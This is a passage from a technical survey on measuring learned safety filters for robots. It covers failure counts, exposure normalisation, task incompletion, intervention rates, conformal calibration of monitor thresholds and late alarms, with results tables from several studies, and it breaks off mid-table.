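The best possible peak harm is also 0.1499. Of the two reduced versions, the one with the higher safety rate does more harm when failure is unavoidable. The 83.9% figure is uncertain because its standard deviation over three training runs is 28 percentage points.

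### Comparing only the failures that all methods share

In Zhang and colleagues' second test, a simulated humanoid is pushed near a region that it must not enter, which represents the space around a person. No exact solution exists for a humanoid robot, so they treated the episodes where every method failed as the difficult cases. In those episodes only, they measured how far any part of the robot went into the region. The harm figures below appear to be in metres. ROCBF is a competing filter based on a simplified model of the robot, with a setting that controls how cautious it is.

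| Method | Safety rate | Peak harm in common failures |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 21.5% | 0.253 |
| ROCBF, setting 0 | 84.5% | 0.172 |
| ROCBF, setting 0.1 | 83.4% | 0.175 |
| ROCBF, setting 1 | 78.6% | 0.165 |
| ROCBF, setting 5 | 60.1% | 0.166 |
| FAITH | 85.5% | 0.153 |

Using the same episodes for every method controls for the difficulty of the pushes. FAITH fails in about 600 of 4,096 episodes, and the robot without a filter fails in about 3,200. If the researchers had averaged each method's harm over its own failures, FAITH's average would have come mostly from the hardest pushes, while the unfiltered robot's average would have included many lighter ones. A good filter could appear to cause worse failures because it had prevented the mild failures.

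But the comparison leaves out every failure that at least one method avoided. At most about 600 failures can be common to all the methods, so the comparison excludes more than 2,600 of the failures that occurred without a filter. The set of common failures also depends on which methods are compared. Adding a filter that never failed would leave the set empty, even though the other filters hadn't changed.

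FAITH is best on both measures, but the four ROCBF settings rank differently on each. Setting 0 has the highest safety rate of the four, and setting 1 has the lowest peak harm. Their mean peak harms differ by only 0.007, which is too little to support a firm ranking, because each mean would have a standard error of about 0.006 even with 600 common failures. Comparing harm episode by episode could be more precise, but the published table gives only the mean and spread for each method.

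Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that depth is an incomplete measure of harm because it does not account for the severity of the impact or any injury. A hand resting 15 cm inside the region scores the same as one swinging through it at that depth. Falls also do not count as failures, so the robot can avoid a failure by falling away from the region.

### Exposure

A robot that never picks up a glass can't drop one. The number of chances it has to fail is its exposure, and the expected number of failures is

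Expected failures = number of chances × failures per chance

A lower failure count can mean that the robot became more reliable or had fewer chances to fail. The simplest correction is to divide by time. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) defines the collision rate as the number of collision events in each episode divided by its length in steps, averaged over episodes. This compares long and short episodes more fairly than a plain count, but a step spent waiting far from any object counts as much as one spent reaching between glasses. Ending episodes at the first collision also distorts the rate, because a collision at step 10 gives an episode a rate of 0.1, while one at step 1,000 gives 0.001.

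Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, divide by the situations in which a safety rule applies. They tested seven robot policies on simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks, without safety filters. Each rule has a triggering event. For example, letting go of an object triggers the rule that it must come to rest within five seconds. For N triggering events, V violations and U time steps in violation, they report

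Violations per trigger = V / N

Time in violation per trigger = U / N

Most monitors of this type stop at the first violation of a rule. One monitor instead resets once the robot has recovered, so it can record several violations in one run. On the kitchen tasks, it recorded an average of 3 to 4.5 collision violations in runs that had at least one. A count of failed runs would have missed the repeat violations.

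The raw and normalised figures give different results in several places. In one comparison, the researchers tested three versions of the same policy that differed in training. From the least to the most capable version, task success rose from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations and triggering events both fell by 26%. Violations per trigger stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The most capable version caused fewer violations because it met fewer risky situations, perhaps because it made fewer clumsy retries.

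Task length also affects the two measures differently. From the shortest kitchen tasks to the longest, the share of runs with a violation rises fivefold, from 12% to 60%, while violations per trigger rise about 2.5 times, from about 0.03 to 0.075. Longer tasks therefore contain more risky moments, and the policies are more likely to commit a violation at each one. The policies rank in the same order under both measures, so in these tests the normalisation helps to explain the failures but doesn't change which policy looks safest.

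The number of violations per trigger can exceed 1, so it is not always a probability. For the rule against touching clean objects after touching raw food, it ranges from 1.15 to 1.96 because one contamination can lead to several violations.

A more serious problem for safety filters is that the collision rule's trigger is an unwanted contact. The contact counts as a violation only if it lasts more than 20 frames (one second), a limit Huang and colleagues set at the 90th percentile of the contact durations they measured. The normalised rate therefore measures how often an unwanted contact becomes a long one. A filter that prevented half of the short contacts and half of the long ones would halve the violations but leave this rate unchanged.

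### Conditioning on contact with an object

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, use a simpler correction. They call a run "engaged" once the robot touches an object relevant to its task, and compute the violation rate among engaged runs only. Violations that occur before this contact don't count against the policy. Runs continue after a violation, but each gets a single verdict, so the measure is based on failed runs, and

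Violation rate over all runs = share of engaged runs × violation rate among engaged runs

Three policies were tested before and after training on demonstrations of safe behaviour. The test had 200 simulated household tasks, each run three times. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the published rates.

| Policy | Engaged runs | Violations, engaged runs | Violations, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
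| π0, before | 56% | 30% | 16.7% |
| π0, after | 96% | 25% | 23.8% |
| SmolVLA, before | 33% | 51% | 16.8% |
| SmolVLA, after | 89% | 42% | 37.3% |
| π0.5, before | 41% | 54% | 22.3% |
| π0.5, after | 84% | 21% | 17.5% |

Training lowered the violation rate among engaged runs (those in which the policy touched something) for all three policies, but it raised the rate over all runs for π0 and SmolVLA. SmolVLA's overall rate rose because it touched something in almost three times as many runs after training. Before training, the policies completed fewer than 2% of tasks, and much of their apparent safety came from never reaching the objects.

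Engagement is a coarse measure of exposure. A robot that brushes a jar and then stops counts as engaged, and so does one that closes the jar and carries it across the table. The more capable policies probably face more risk after first contact, so even the normalised rate may understate their improvement.

The condition could also bias a comparison of filters. If one filter keeps the robot away from objects in the hardest scenes, its engaged runs will be easier than those of a filter that lets the robot try. A tester can check for this by comparing the filters only on scenes where the robot touched an object under both, although this has the same drawback as comparing only common failures.

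### Choosing a count and its denominator

Raw counts are the right basis for decisions about total harm. Replacing the original SmolVLA with the trained one would more than double the number of runs with violations. The improvement per engaged run would not reduce the damage, although the robot would also complete more tasks.

Normalised counts show how reliably a robot handles each risky situation, and a robot can't improve them by doing nothing. They also help predict failures under a different workload. If a robot drops 2% of the glasses it lifts and a new job involves 500 lifts a day, the expected number of drops is ten a day. This assumes the new lifts are about as difficult as those in the test.

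The main denominator for comparing filters should be something they can't change, such as a fixed list of starting states or tasks. Failure rates per hour can be misleading when a filter slows the robot down. Suppose a robot without a filter completes 60 tasks in an hour with six collisions. With a filter, it takes two hours to complete the same tasks and still has six collisions. Collisions per hour fall from six to three, but collisions per task stay at 0.1. Failures per triggering event are useful for finding out why a filter helps, provided the tester also reports the number of events.

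| Purpose | Suitable count | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing filters when any failure is unacceptable | Failed runs | Number of runs, their length and starting states |
| Estimating how often someone must repair or reset something | Failure events | Tasks attempted or hours of use, and the rule that separates events |
| Assessing damage that builds up over time, such as overheating | Seconds in failure | Total running time, and whether runs stop at a failure |
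| Estimating damage or injury | Harm in physical units | Number of all runs, including those without harm |
| Finding out which situations a robot handles badly | Failures per opportunity | Number of opportunities and their definition |

For the bag of sweets, the number of sweets spilled would serve as the measure of harm.

Even a well-chosen count from simulation may not predict how often a real robot will fail. Peng and colleagues compared three trained policies in simulation and on a real arm, in 12 matched settings with 30 runs each. The share of runs that were both successful and safe correlated at 0.88 between simulation and hardware, but the violation rate correlated at only 0.09. Part of the disagreement may arise because the real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones and a person judged the real runs.

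## Too much caution: task success, interventions and refused safe actions

A filter that freezes the robot can have a safety rate of 100%, because none of the counts so far measures whether the robot finished its task. Testers therefore also record task completion for each run, and some measure how much harmless activity the filter blocked.

### Safe success, failure and incompletion

A run is a safe success if the robot finishes its task without a failure, a failure if the robot enters the failure set at any point, and an incompletion if it does neither before time runs out. Every run has exactly one of these outcomes, so

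Safe success rate + failure rate + incompletion rate = 1

The safety rate is the sum of the safe success rate and the incompletion rate, so a filter that stalls the robot can score as high as one that helps it finish safely.

The ordinary task success rate doesn't solve this problem, because it includes runs that finish the task after a safety failure. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot policies without filters on 97 simulated tasks, each with a built-in hazard. With plain instructions, the policies finished the task in 33.7% of runs, but safely in only 9.8%. They violated the safety condition in 69.7% of runs, and in the remaining 20.5% they stayed safe but didn't finish the task.

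Luo and colleagues warn that a policy can have few violations because it rarely acts. When the instructions included a general reminder to be safe, the policy GR00T had a violation rate of 38% on tasks where the hazard is in the final placement of an object, compared with 59% for Cosmos3. But GR00T finished only 10% of all tasks, compared with 53% for Cosmos3, so GR00T may often have not got as far as placing the object.

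Filters can produce the same effect. In the simulated block task, Nakamura and colleagues compared their latent filter with one based on SQRL, an earlier method that rejects any action whose estimated risk of future failure exceeds a limit. Both filters used the same world model and corrected the same task policy from 50 starting positions.

| Controller | Safe success | Failure | Incompletion |
|---|---|---|---|
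| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Lowering SQRL's risk limit from 0.1 to 0.05 cut failures from 14 to 11, but it also cut safe successes from 34 to 4. At the lower limit, SQRL's safety rate was 78%, two percentage points below the latent filter's, but the latent filter finished the task safely ten times as often. The comparison covers only two SQRL limits and one latent filter threshold, so a SQRL limit between 0.05 and 0.1 might do better than either limit tested.

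### What an incompletion costs

Seo and colleagues report the same three outcomes for their own block task, with 1,000 starting positions and nine controllers. Four of the controllers are versions of their uncertainty-aware filter that detect unfamiliar situations in different ways. Seo and colleagues recommend the version based on network disagreement. "Successes only" is a filter trained on successful runs that treats everything unfamiliar as a failure. CQL and COMBO are training methods that give low values to unfamiliar actions.

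| Controller | Safe success | Failure | Incompletion | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| CQL | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 2.3% |
| COMBO | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 54.8% |
| Successes only | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 13.5% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7.2% |
| Total uncertainty | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 50.9% |
| Maximum noise | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 38.7% |
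| Density | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 27.9% |
| Network disagreement | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 37.7% |

Total uncertainty has the fewest failures, but its safe success rate is lower than the unfiltered task policy's. Per 1,000 runs, it prevents about 20 more failures than network disagreement and leaves about 200 more runs incomplete.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a failure is than an incompletion. If an incompletion has a penalty of 1 and a failure has a penalty of c, the total penalty per 1,000 runs is 180c + 280 for total uncertainty and 200c + 80 for network disagreement. The totals are equal at c = 10, although rounding means the break-even value could be anywhere from 6 to 21. Total uncertainty is the better choice only if c is at least the break-even value.

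Cao and Bansal (2026) argue in *When World Models Lie* that a failure is worse than an incompletion, because a failure is irreversible while an incompletion leaves the system intact and able to continue. That is true of an arm that stops beside a vase, but less so of a vehicle that stops in traffic. The incompletion rate also depends on the time limit, since a longer run gives a slow robot more time both to finish and to fail.

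### Intervention rate

The last column of the table is the intervention rate, the share of control steps at which the filter replaces the task policy's action. It is easy to record, even on hardware, because it needs no true labels. But it combines justified interventions with needless ones. If u is the share of proposed actions that are truly unsafe, then

Intervention rate = u × (1 − false-safe rate) + (1 − u) × (false-alarm rate)

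where both error rates refer to proposed actions. Suppose a reckless task policy proposes unsafe actions 40% of the time. A perfect monitor then intervenes at 40% of steps. With a careful policy that proposes unsafe actions 2% of the time, a monitor that catches every danger but also rejects a tenth of safe actions intervenes at only about 12% of steps. The worse monitor has the lower intervention rate.

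The intervention rate alone is a poor guide to how well a filter prevents failures. In Seo and colleagues' results, COMBO and total uncertainty both override about half of all steps, but 41% of runs fail with COMBO, the same as without a filter, and 18% fail with total uncertainty.

The value of u can also rise because of the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* cites earlier findings that a task policy trained without knowledge of the filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. A single obstacle can then cause many justified interventions. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the task policy trains with the filter active and learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides, so the same filter would intervene less often.

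What the robot does after a refusal also affects how many tasks it finishes. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated an arm carrying objects past a battery, where a conductive object can cause a short circuit if it comes close to both terminals at once. They changed only the fallback action and kept the monitor and its safety margin fixed. Holding still lowered task success by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with retreating, and did not reduce the hazard. Task success probably fell because the task policy proposes much the same action again when the arm hasn't moved. Someone who saw only the unfinished tasks might blame the monitor for being too strict.

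Replaying recorded runs measures needless interference more directly. Cao and Bansal did this on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin. They replayed action sequences that had failed without a filter and others that had succeeded, then counted how many failures each filter prevented and how many successes it preserved. A success that turns into a failure or a stall under the filter counts against the filter, however often it intervened.

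### Comparing filters at the same false-safe rate

Almost any filter can refuse fewer safe actions if its designer lets it accept more unsafe ones. The result of comparing two filters at arbitrary thresholds therefore depends on how cautiously the thresholds were set as well as on how good the monitors are.

Giving two filters the same numerical setting doesn't make the comparison fair. Cao and colleagues compared a rule that rejects an action if it brings the object within a given margin of both terminals with a rule that rejects it for coming that close to either one. With a margin of 20 mm, the "both" rule would have rejected 0.2% of the task policy's actions and the "either" rule 10.9%. With 40 mm, the figures were 3.7% and 41.9%. But when the researchers varied each rule's margin and plotted task success against the remaining hazard, the two curves nearly coincided, so the "either" rule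 with a smaller margin gave about the same balance of safety and success as the "both" rule.

Other differences remain when hazard rates are comparable. The "both" rule completed 60.4% of tasks, while the best of four simpler rules, which blocks off the gap between the terminals, completed 37.0%.

When testers know the true labels, they can match the monitors' false-safe rates directly and compare only their refusals. This requires a way to choose a threshold that gives the desired rate on new cases as well as recorded ones.

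### Conformal calibration step by step

Conformal calibration chooses that threshold from a set of recorded dangers. Suppose a monitor gives each proposed action a danger score, and the filter refuses any action that scores τ or more. To limit the false-safe rate to δ, a tester takes four steps:

1. Fix the monitor, then collect n truly unsafe cases that played no part in its training.
2. Compute the monitor's score for each case and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
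3. Multiply δ by n + 1 and round down to a whole number k, which must be at least 1.
4. Set τ to the k-th lowest score.

Kim and colleagues did this for a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle over a plate. They recorded 50 spills and chose a limit of 12%. Since 0.12 × 51 = 6.12, k is 6, and the threshold is the sixth-lowest predicted probability of a spill among the 50 recordings.

This works because of how the score of a new unsafe case ranks among the n recorded ones. If all n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking (ignoring ties). The filter accepts the new case only if its score is below τ, which puts it among the lowest k. The probability that it ranks among the lowest k is k/(n + 1), which is at most δ. For the spills, this is 6/51, or 11.8%.

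Scores are exchangeable if the cases are independent draws from the same distribution and nobody adjusted the monitor after seeing them. Successive moments of one run are not independent, so Kim and colleagues took one score from each recording. Because k must be at least 1, a limit of 2% requires at least 49 recorded dangers, and a limit of 0.2% requires at least 499.

The guarantee is "marginal", meaning that the probability is averaged over both the new case and the random choice of calibration cases. A particular calibrated filter may therefore miss more than 12% of dangers. With 50 independent spills and k = 6, the true false-safe rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, and it exceeds 12% for about 44% of sets. With 598 calibration cases and a limit of 2%, the standard deviation is only about half a percentage point.

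The calculation doesn't include safe actions, so even a useless monitor can meet the limit. If the monitor's scores were random, the calibrated filter would accept about 12% of dangerous actions and about 12% of safe ones.

### Full and empty bottles

The pouring test of Kim and colleagues is close to this case. The bottle was either full of rice or empty, and the camera could not show which. One filter used only the camera, while the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper. The task policy proposed short sequences of tilting motions. For each sequence, the filter used a world model to predict the highest probability of a spill and stopped the arm if that probability reached the threshold.

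Calibration gave a threshold of 0.02 for the camera-only filter and 0.24 for the one with touch. The camera-only threshold had to be so low because that model gave a probability below 0.2 to more than half of the sequences that caused spills, while the model with touch did so for only one of 50. If both filters had used a threshold of 0.2, they would have let through these sequences, and the comparison would have been between filters with very different false-safe rates.

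The team then ran each calibrated filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one. A run ended when the bottle spilled or the filter first intervened.

| Filter | Full bottles poured | Empty bottles poured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Each filter let seven of the 50 full bottles spill, close to the six that the target implies, so they would have looked equal in a test with only full bottles. With empty bottles, where pouring is harmless, the camera-only filter blocked 82% of runs and the filter with touch blocked 40%.

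The camera-only filter was barely better than blocking 86% of pours at random, which would let through 14% of pours from empty bottles and 14% from full ones. The touch sensor gave the other filter information about the bottle's contents, so it allowed more pours from empty bottles without allowing more spills from full ones, but it still blocked two in five harmless pours.

Exchangeability is plausible here because the same task policy produced the calibration spills and the test runs, and each run ended as soon as the filter intervened. The filter therefore could not steer the robot into situations absent from the calibration data.

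### Overlap: refusals that a latent state makes unavoidable

A filter may refuse safe actions because its classifier is poorly trained or because its latent state lacks the information needed to recognise them. Mootz and colleagues propose a measure of the second problem, called overlap. They take logged transitions from their maze, each with a state, an action and a label marking the action as safe or a hazard, and group those with similar latent states and similar actions into cells. Overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

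Suppose the first of three cells has 50 safe transitions and no hazards, the second has 40 safe transitions and 2 hazards, and the third has 10 safe transitions and 30 hazards. Of the 100 safe transitions, 50 share a cell with a hazard, so the overlap is 50%.

Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard must refuse at least this share of safe transitions. Let cell j contain a_j safe transitions and b_j hazards. To accept no hazard, the filter has to refuse every cell where b_j is at least 1, and with it all the safe transitions in that cell. The share of safe transitions refused is therefore at least

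Overlap = (sum of a_j over cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (sum of a_j over all cells)

A filter that refuses exactly those cells refuses exactly this share, so no higher minimum is possible.

The result applies only to filters that treat every transition in a cell the same way. A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell and may refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. The overlap also depends on cell size, because a single hazard makes every safe transition in its cell count towards the overlap. The main test divided 96,000 transitions among 900 cells, or about 107 per cell. With half as many cells, the overlap rose for all the latent states tested, and with twice as many it fell. The overlap is useful for comparing latent states at one cell size, but its absolute value means little.

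### Three designs at a 2% limit

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap and conformal calibration to compare three filter designs for the maze. They differ in how the safety labels enter the training:

- The "planner latent" is the latent state of a world model trained without safety labels. Only the classifier on top of it learns from the labels.
- The "jointly trained latent" comes from a world model that also learns to predict the labels.
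- The "safety latent" comes from a separate, smaller encoder trained on the labels alone. The world model remains unchanged and is used only for planning.

All three designs used the same type of classifier, calibrated at δ = 0.02 with one hazard from each of 598 episodes. The team also tested them on 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the hazard and accepts the safe action.

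| Measure | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Hazards accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| Scene pairs separated | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |

All three filters accept about 2% of hazards, so their refusal rates on safe actions can be compared. The filter that uses the safety latent refuses 16% of safe actions, about half as many as either of the others. It also refuses the fewest at every stricter limit tested. At δ = 0.002, it refuses 28% of safe actions, compared with 67% for the planner latent and 64% for the jointly trained latent. At δ = 0.2, all three refuse about 4%.

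The ranking of the other two designs is uncertain. The jointly trained latent has slightly less overlap than the planner latent but slightly more refusals, and the difference in refusals is smaller than the variation between calibration sets.

The scene pairs show that the encoder leaves the block out of the planner latent, although the block is visible in the camera images. The filter makes the same decision in both scenes of every pair. It refuses both actions in 484 pairs and accepts both in 116.

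Some of the refusals must come from the classifier itself rather than from missing information. Mootz and colleagues also trained it on the full state, which includes the block's position and everything else needed to label an action correctly, and it still refused 26% of safe actions at the same limit. A better classifier might narrow the gap between the designs, but it could not recover a block's position once the encoder has discarded it.

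The team then let a planner steer the ball towards a goal with each filter active. Of 150 episodes, 109 had a reachable goal. An episode ended when the ball reached the goal, at the first contact or after 60 actions. The first three result columns cover the 109 episodes. The last column covers all 150 and also includes contacts with walls and the block.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped without contact | Braked at least once | Contacts |
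|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Full state | 74% | 22% | 50% | 3% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 79% | 4% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 81% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 57% | 7% |

The full-state filter braked in half of the episodes, yet the ball reached slightly more goals than without a filter, so here too frequent intervention was not a sign of excess caution. The filters on the planner latent and the jointly trained latent roughly halved the number of goals reached.

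The safety latent reaches the goal as often as the unfiltered planner but has the most contacts of the four filters. This may be because a ball that keeps moving has more chances to hit something than one that has stopped. The filter in this experiment also used a different classifier, which was trained together with its encoder and refused 19% of safe actions instead of 16%. All these results come from one simulated maze and one world model.

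### What the 2% limit does not cover

The planner-latent filter accepts 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those due to the block. The overall rate is lower because most hazards involve walls, which the filter handles well. If the block accounts for a tenth of hazards, missing 15% of block hazards adds only 1.5 points to the overall rate. The conformal guarantee is an average over all hazards, in the proportions found in the calibration data. If the robot moved to a maze with more blocks, the overall rate would rise.

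A tester who knows about such a group can calibrate on it separately. A 2% limit would require at least 49 block hazards, and the filter would have to use the stricter of the two thresholds. With the planner latent, the filter would then refuse even more safe actions, because it cannot locate the block.

The limit also applies to each hazardous action, not to each run. If a robot proposes 50 hazardous actions in a day, a filter with a 2% false-safe rate accepts one of them on average.

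Finally, the calibration hazards came from random actions, while the planner chooses actions that lead towards a goal. The five random pushes in a logged action partly cancel out, but the planner holds one push for all five steps and can build up more speed. The hazards it causes may therefore score differently from the logged ones, and the 2% guarantee does not cover them. Mootz and colleagues list this as future work. The filter can cause a similar mismatch. Cao and Bansal point out that a filtered robot regularly performs recovery actions, so exchangeability can fail if the calibration runs contain none.

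### Thresholds that adapt during use

Adaptive conformal inference avoids the exchangeability assumption by correcting the threshold as the robot runs. The method starts with a target error rate α and a working rate α_t, which it updates after each step:

α_(t+1) = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the latest prediction was wrong by more than the current allowance and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how fast the working rate adjusts. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers the working rate by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and a correct prediction raises it by 0.01. One error cancels four correct predictions, so the long-run error rate settles near one in five.

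If the working rate starts at α, the observed error rate after T steps differs from α by at most (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(Tλ), for any sequence of data. With the same settings, this bound is about 3 percentage points after 600 steps but 28 after 60, so the guarantee is weak for short runs.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) compares the learned value of an action with an updated estimate one step later. Its guarantee covers errors, defined as drops between the two that are larger than the current allowance. These errors are different from missed dangers, which can't be counted without knowing what would have happened after each action the filter refused. If the value function is consistently wrong, the two estimates can agree while the robot heads for a crash.

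In a test by Cao and Bansal, a Dubins car entered a slippery zone and sped up by half. The score used by Huriot and colleagues stayed at zero for several steps, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal therefore measure the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one inferred from the next camera image. This distance rose as soon as the car sped up, and their filter steered the car away in time. Their guarantee concerns prediction errors, and they state that the method does not formally guarantee safety.

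Adaptive thresholds can still improve the balance between caution and safety. Huriot and colleagues tested theirs on a simulated car that had 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as possible. The table gives averages over 25 runs. A step counts as unsafe if the learned value is negative, so the safety figures depend on the same value function that the filter uses.

| Controller | Unsafe steps | Steps overridden | Goals reached |
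|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | 0 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive threshold, α = 0.2 | 36 | 424 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive threshold, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

With α = 0.2, the adaptive filter has about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the fixed one, and nearly the same number of overrides and goals. With either filter, the car reached only about a fifth as many goals as it did without one.

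## Why a good monitor score does not ensure safe behaviour

Conformal calibration can hold a monitor's false-safe rate near 2%, and a good encoder can keep its false alarms low as well. To conclude from such a score that the robot will stay safe, a tester needs four further premises:

- The test states resemble the states the robot meets in use.
- Errors are rare over a whole run as well as per decision.
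- The fallback policy prevents the failure when it takes over.
- The alarm comes while there is still time to prevent the failure.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) restates a theorem that a robot starting from a certified state stays safe under any task policy if it has a valid monitor, fallback policy and rule for intervening. Sue and colleagues prove a similar result for their own filter, but say that the guarantee lapses when the learned value function is inexact. Learned value functions are always inexact, so the theorem's conditions need testing.

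### How errors add up over a run

Suppose the task policy makes k hazardous proposals during a run, and the monitor misses each with probability δ. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − δ)^k

At a false-safe rate of 2%, a monitor has a 64% chance of missing at least one of 50 hazardous proposals. Reducing that chance to 2% would require a false-safe rate of about 0.04%, and conformal calibration at that level requires nearly 2,500 recorded hazards.

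If the labels come from an exact solution, one miss is enough to cause a failure, because the accepted action takes the robot into the unsafe set. Another action might still prevent the failure if the labels come from a fixed backup controller.

Misses are rarely independent. Successive proposals come from nearly the same state, so the monitor tends to make the same mistake on all of them. If its encoder has dropped an object from the latent state, the monitor will misjudge that object at every step. With 50 hazards per run, the same 2% miss rate can therefore mean anything from exactly one miss in every run to 50 misses in one run out of 50 and none in the rest.

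Because the misses cluster, 64% overestimates the share of runs affected. But clustering also means that a filter that misses a hazard once will not catch it later in the same run, and that the failure will recur, so a robot that overlooks a glass vase today will probably overlook it tomorrow.

Trying candidate actions until the monitor accepts one raises the risk of unsafe behaviour, because the search selects for the monitor's mistakes. If there are 16 candidates, all hazardous, and the monitor has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, it wrongly accepts at least one of them 28% of the time.

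### Alarms that come one step late

A monitor for the Dubins car could be perfect except that it raises every alarm one step late. The car moves 5 cm per step, and the unsafe set is 1 m wide across its path, so for any one heading the monitor misses a strip of 0.05 square metres out of about 1.11 square metres of unsafe set. The false-safe rate is therefore 4.5%. With no false alarms, balanced accuracy is 0.977.

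That score falls between those of the two real monitors compared earlier, 0.970 and 0.980. Yet a filter with this monitor would save none of the cars that drove straight at the obstacle, because they would all already be in the unsafe set when the fallback policy took over. A switching threshold above zero could trigger the alarms earlier, so the fault would be easy to fix once someone noticed it. A tester would notice it by measuring the number of steps between the first alarm and the last moment at which a rescue is possible.

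Seo and colleagues show a late alarm in a harder version of their block task, where the blocks vary in size, weight and friction. The task policy pulled the middle block to one side. Their uncertainty-aware filter intervened at the edge of the unsafe set and kept the blocks stable. The ordinary latent filter reacted too late, then moved abruptly and brought a block down. This is a single recorded example, but it shows how a late alarm also makes recovery harder for the fallback policy.

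Some failures give very little warning. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand to move an object through a long series of target positions without dropping it. They saw objects slip out of apparently stable grasps after a barely visible change in finger motion. In simulation with a rubber duck, they compared two filters on the same task policy. One switches to a fallback policy when a learned value function predicts danger. The other has no monitor and adds a small learned correction to every action.

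| Controller | Goals with a drop | Goals reached | Average time to first drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 9.1% | 92.1% | 154 s |
| Switching filter | 8.2% | 79.3% | 154 s |
| Continuous correction | 4.5% | 91.3% | 266 s |

(A run without a drop counts as 500 seconds in the last column.) The switching filter prevents few drops and lowers task success by 13 points. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the continuous correction may do better because it doesn't have to predict when an action becomes unsafe. This explanation is a plausible guess, because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of late alarms from that of a weak fallback policy.

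### Wax on a hotplate

A check on one component can pass at every step while the whole system fails. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) reports such a case for adaptive cruise control, which regulates a car's distance from the vehicle ahead. The check on the filter's predictor passed at all 90,000 recorded steps, but only 149 of 180 runs were safe. The emergency fallback, which can leave the safety constraint violated, acted at 1.4% of steps. A variant with different margins used the fallback about as often but kept 170 runs safe. The recordings alone don't show how many of the failures began with the fallback.

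Kim and colleagues' wax-melting experiment isolates the fallback policy more clearly. The task policy keeps the pan on the hotplate, and the filter has to lift it early enough that the heat still in the pan does not push the wax past the 72°C limit. An infrared camera measures this heat directly, while an ordinary camera shows only whether some of the wax has visibly melted.

The team first measured how much each kind of image reveals about safety. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the encoder's output and asked it whether the wax was overheated. Besides accuracy, they computed the mutual information between the image X and the safety label Y:

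I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is before anyone sees the image, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing the difference between them by H(Y) gives a normalised score, which is 0 if the image reveals nothing about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label. For example, if 10% of images are unsafe, H(Y) is 0.47 bits. A monitor that always answers "safe" then has an accuracy of 0.90 but provides no information about the label. The true H(Y | X) is unknown, so Kim and colleagues used the probe's average prediction loss instead. This loss can't be smaller than H(Y | X), so their figures are lower bounds, and a better classifier might extract more information.

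| Input to the probe | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 0.870 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| Infrared camera | 0.969 | 0.983 | 0.801 |
| Both | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.853 |

The camera-only probe had an accuracy of 0.870, but this and its balanced accuracy together imply that it missed between 62% and 75% of overheated images, as long as most of the test images were safe. Kim and colleagues point out that the information score separates the two cameras more sharply than either form of accuracy. This is partly an effect of scale, because a guessing monitor gets 0.5 on balanced accuracy and 0 on information. Rescaled so that guessing scores 0, the balanced accuracies are 0.25 and 0.97, a wider gap than between the information scores of 0.221 and 0.801. Either balanced accuracy or the information score would have revealed the weakness that plain accuracy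 hid. All of these figures come from a small test set, a tenth of 40 recorded runs.

Next, the team built a latent safety filter on each of three world models and ran each filter 20 times on the real arm. One model received only camera images, and another received both camera and infrared images. The third received only camera images, but during training it had to reconstruct the infrared image as well. The temperatures below are converted from the published infrared brightness.

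| Measure | Camera only | Camera and infrared | Camera only, trained to predict infrared |
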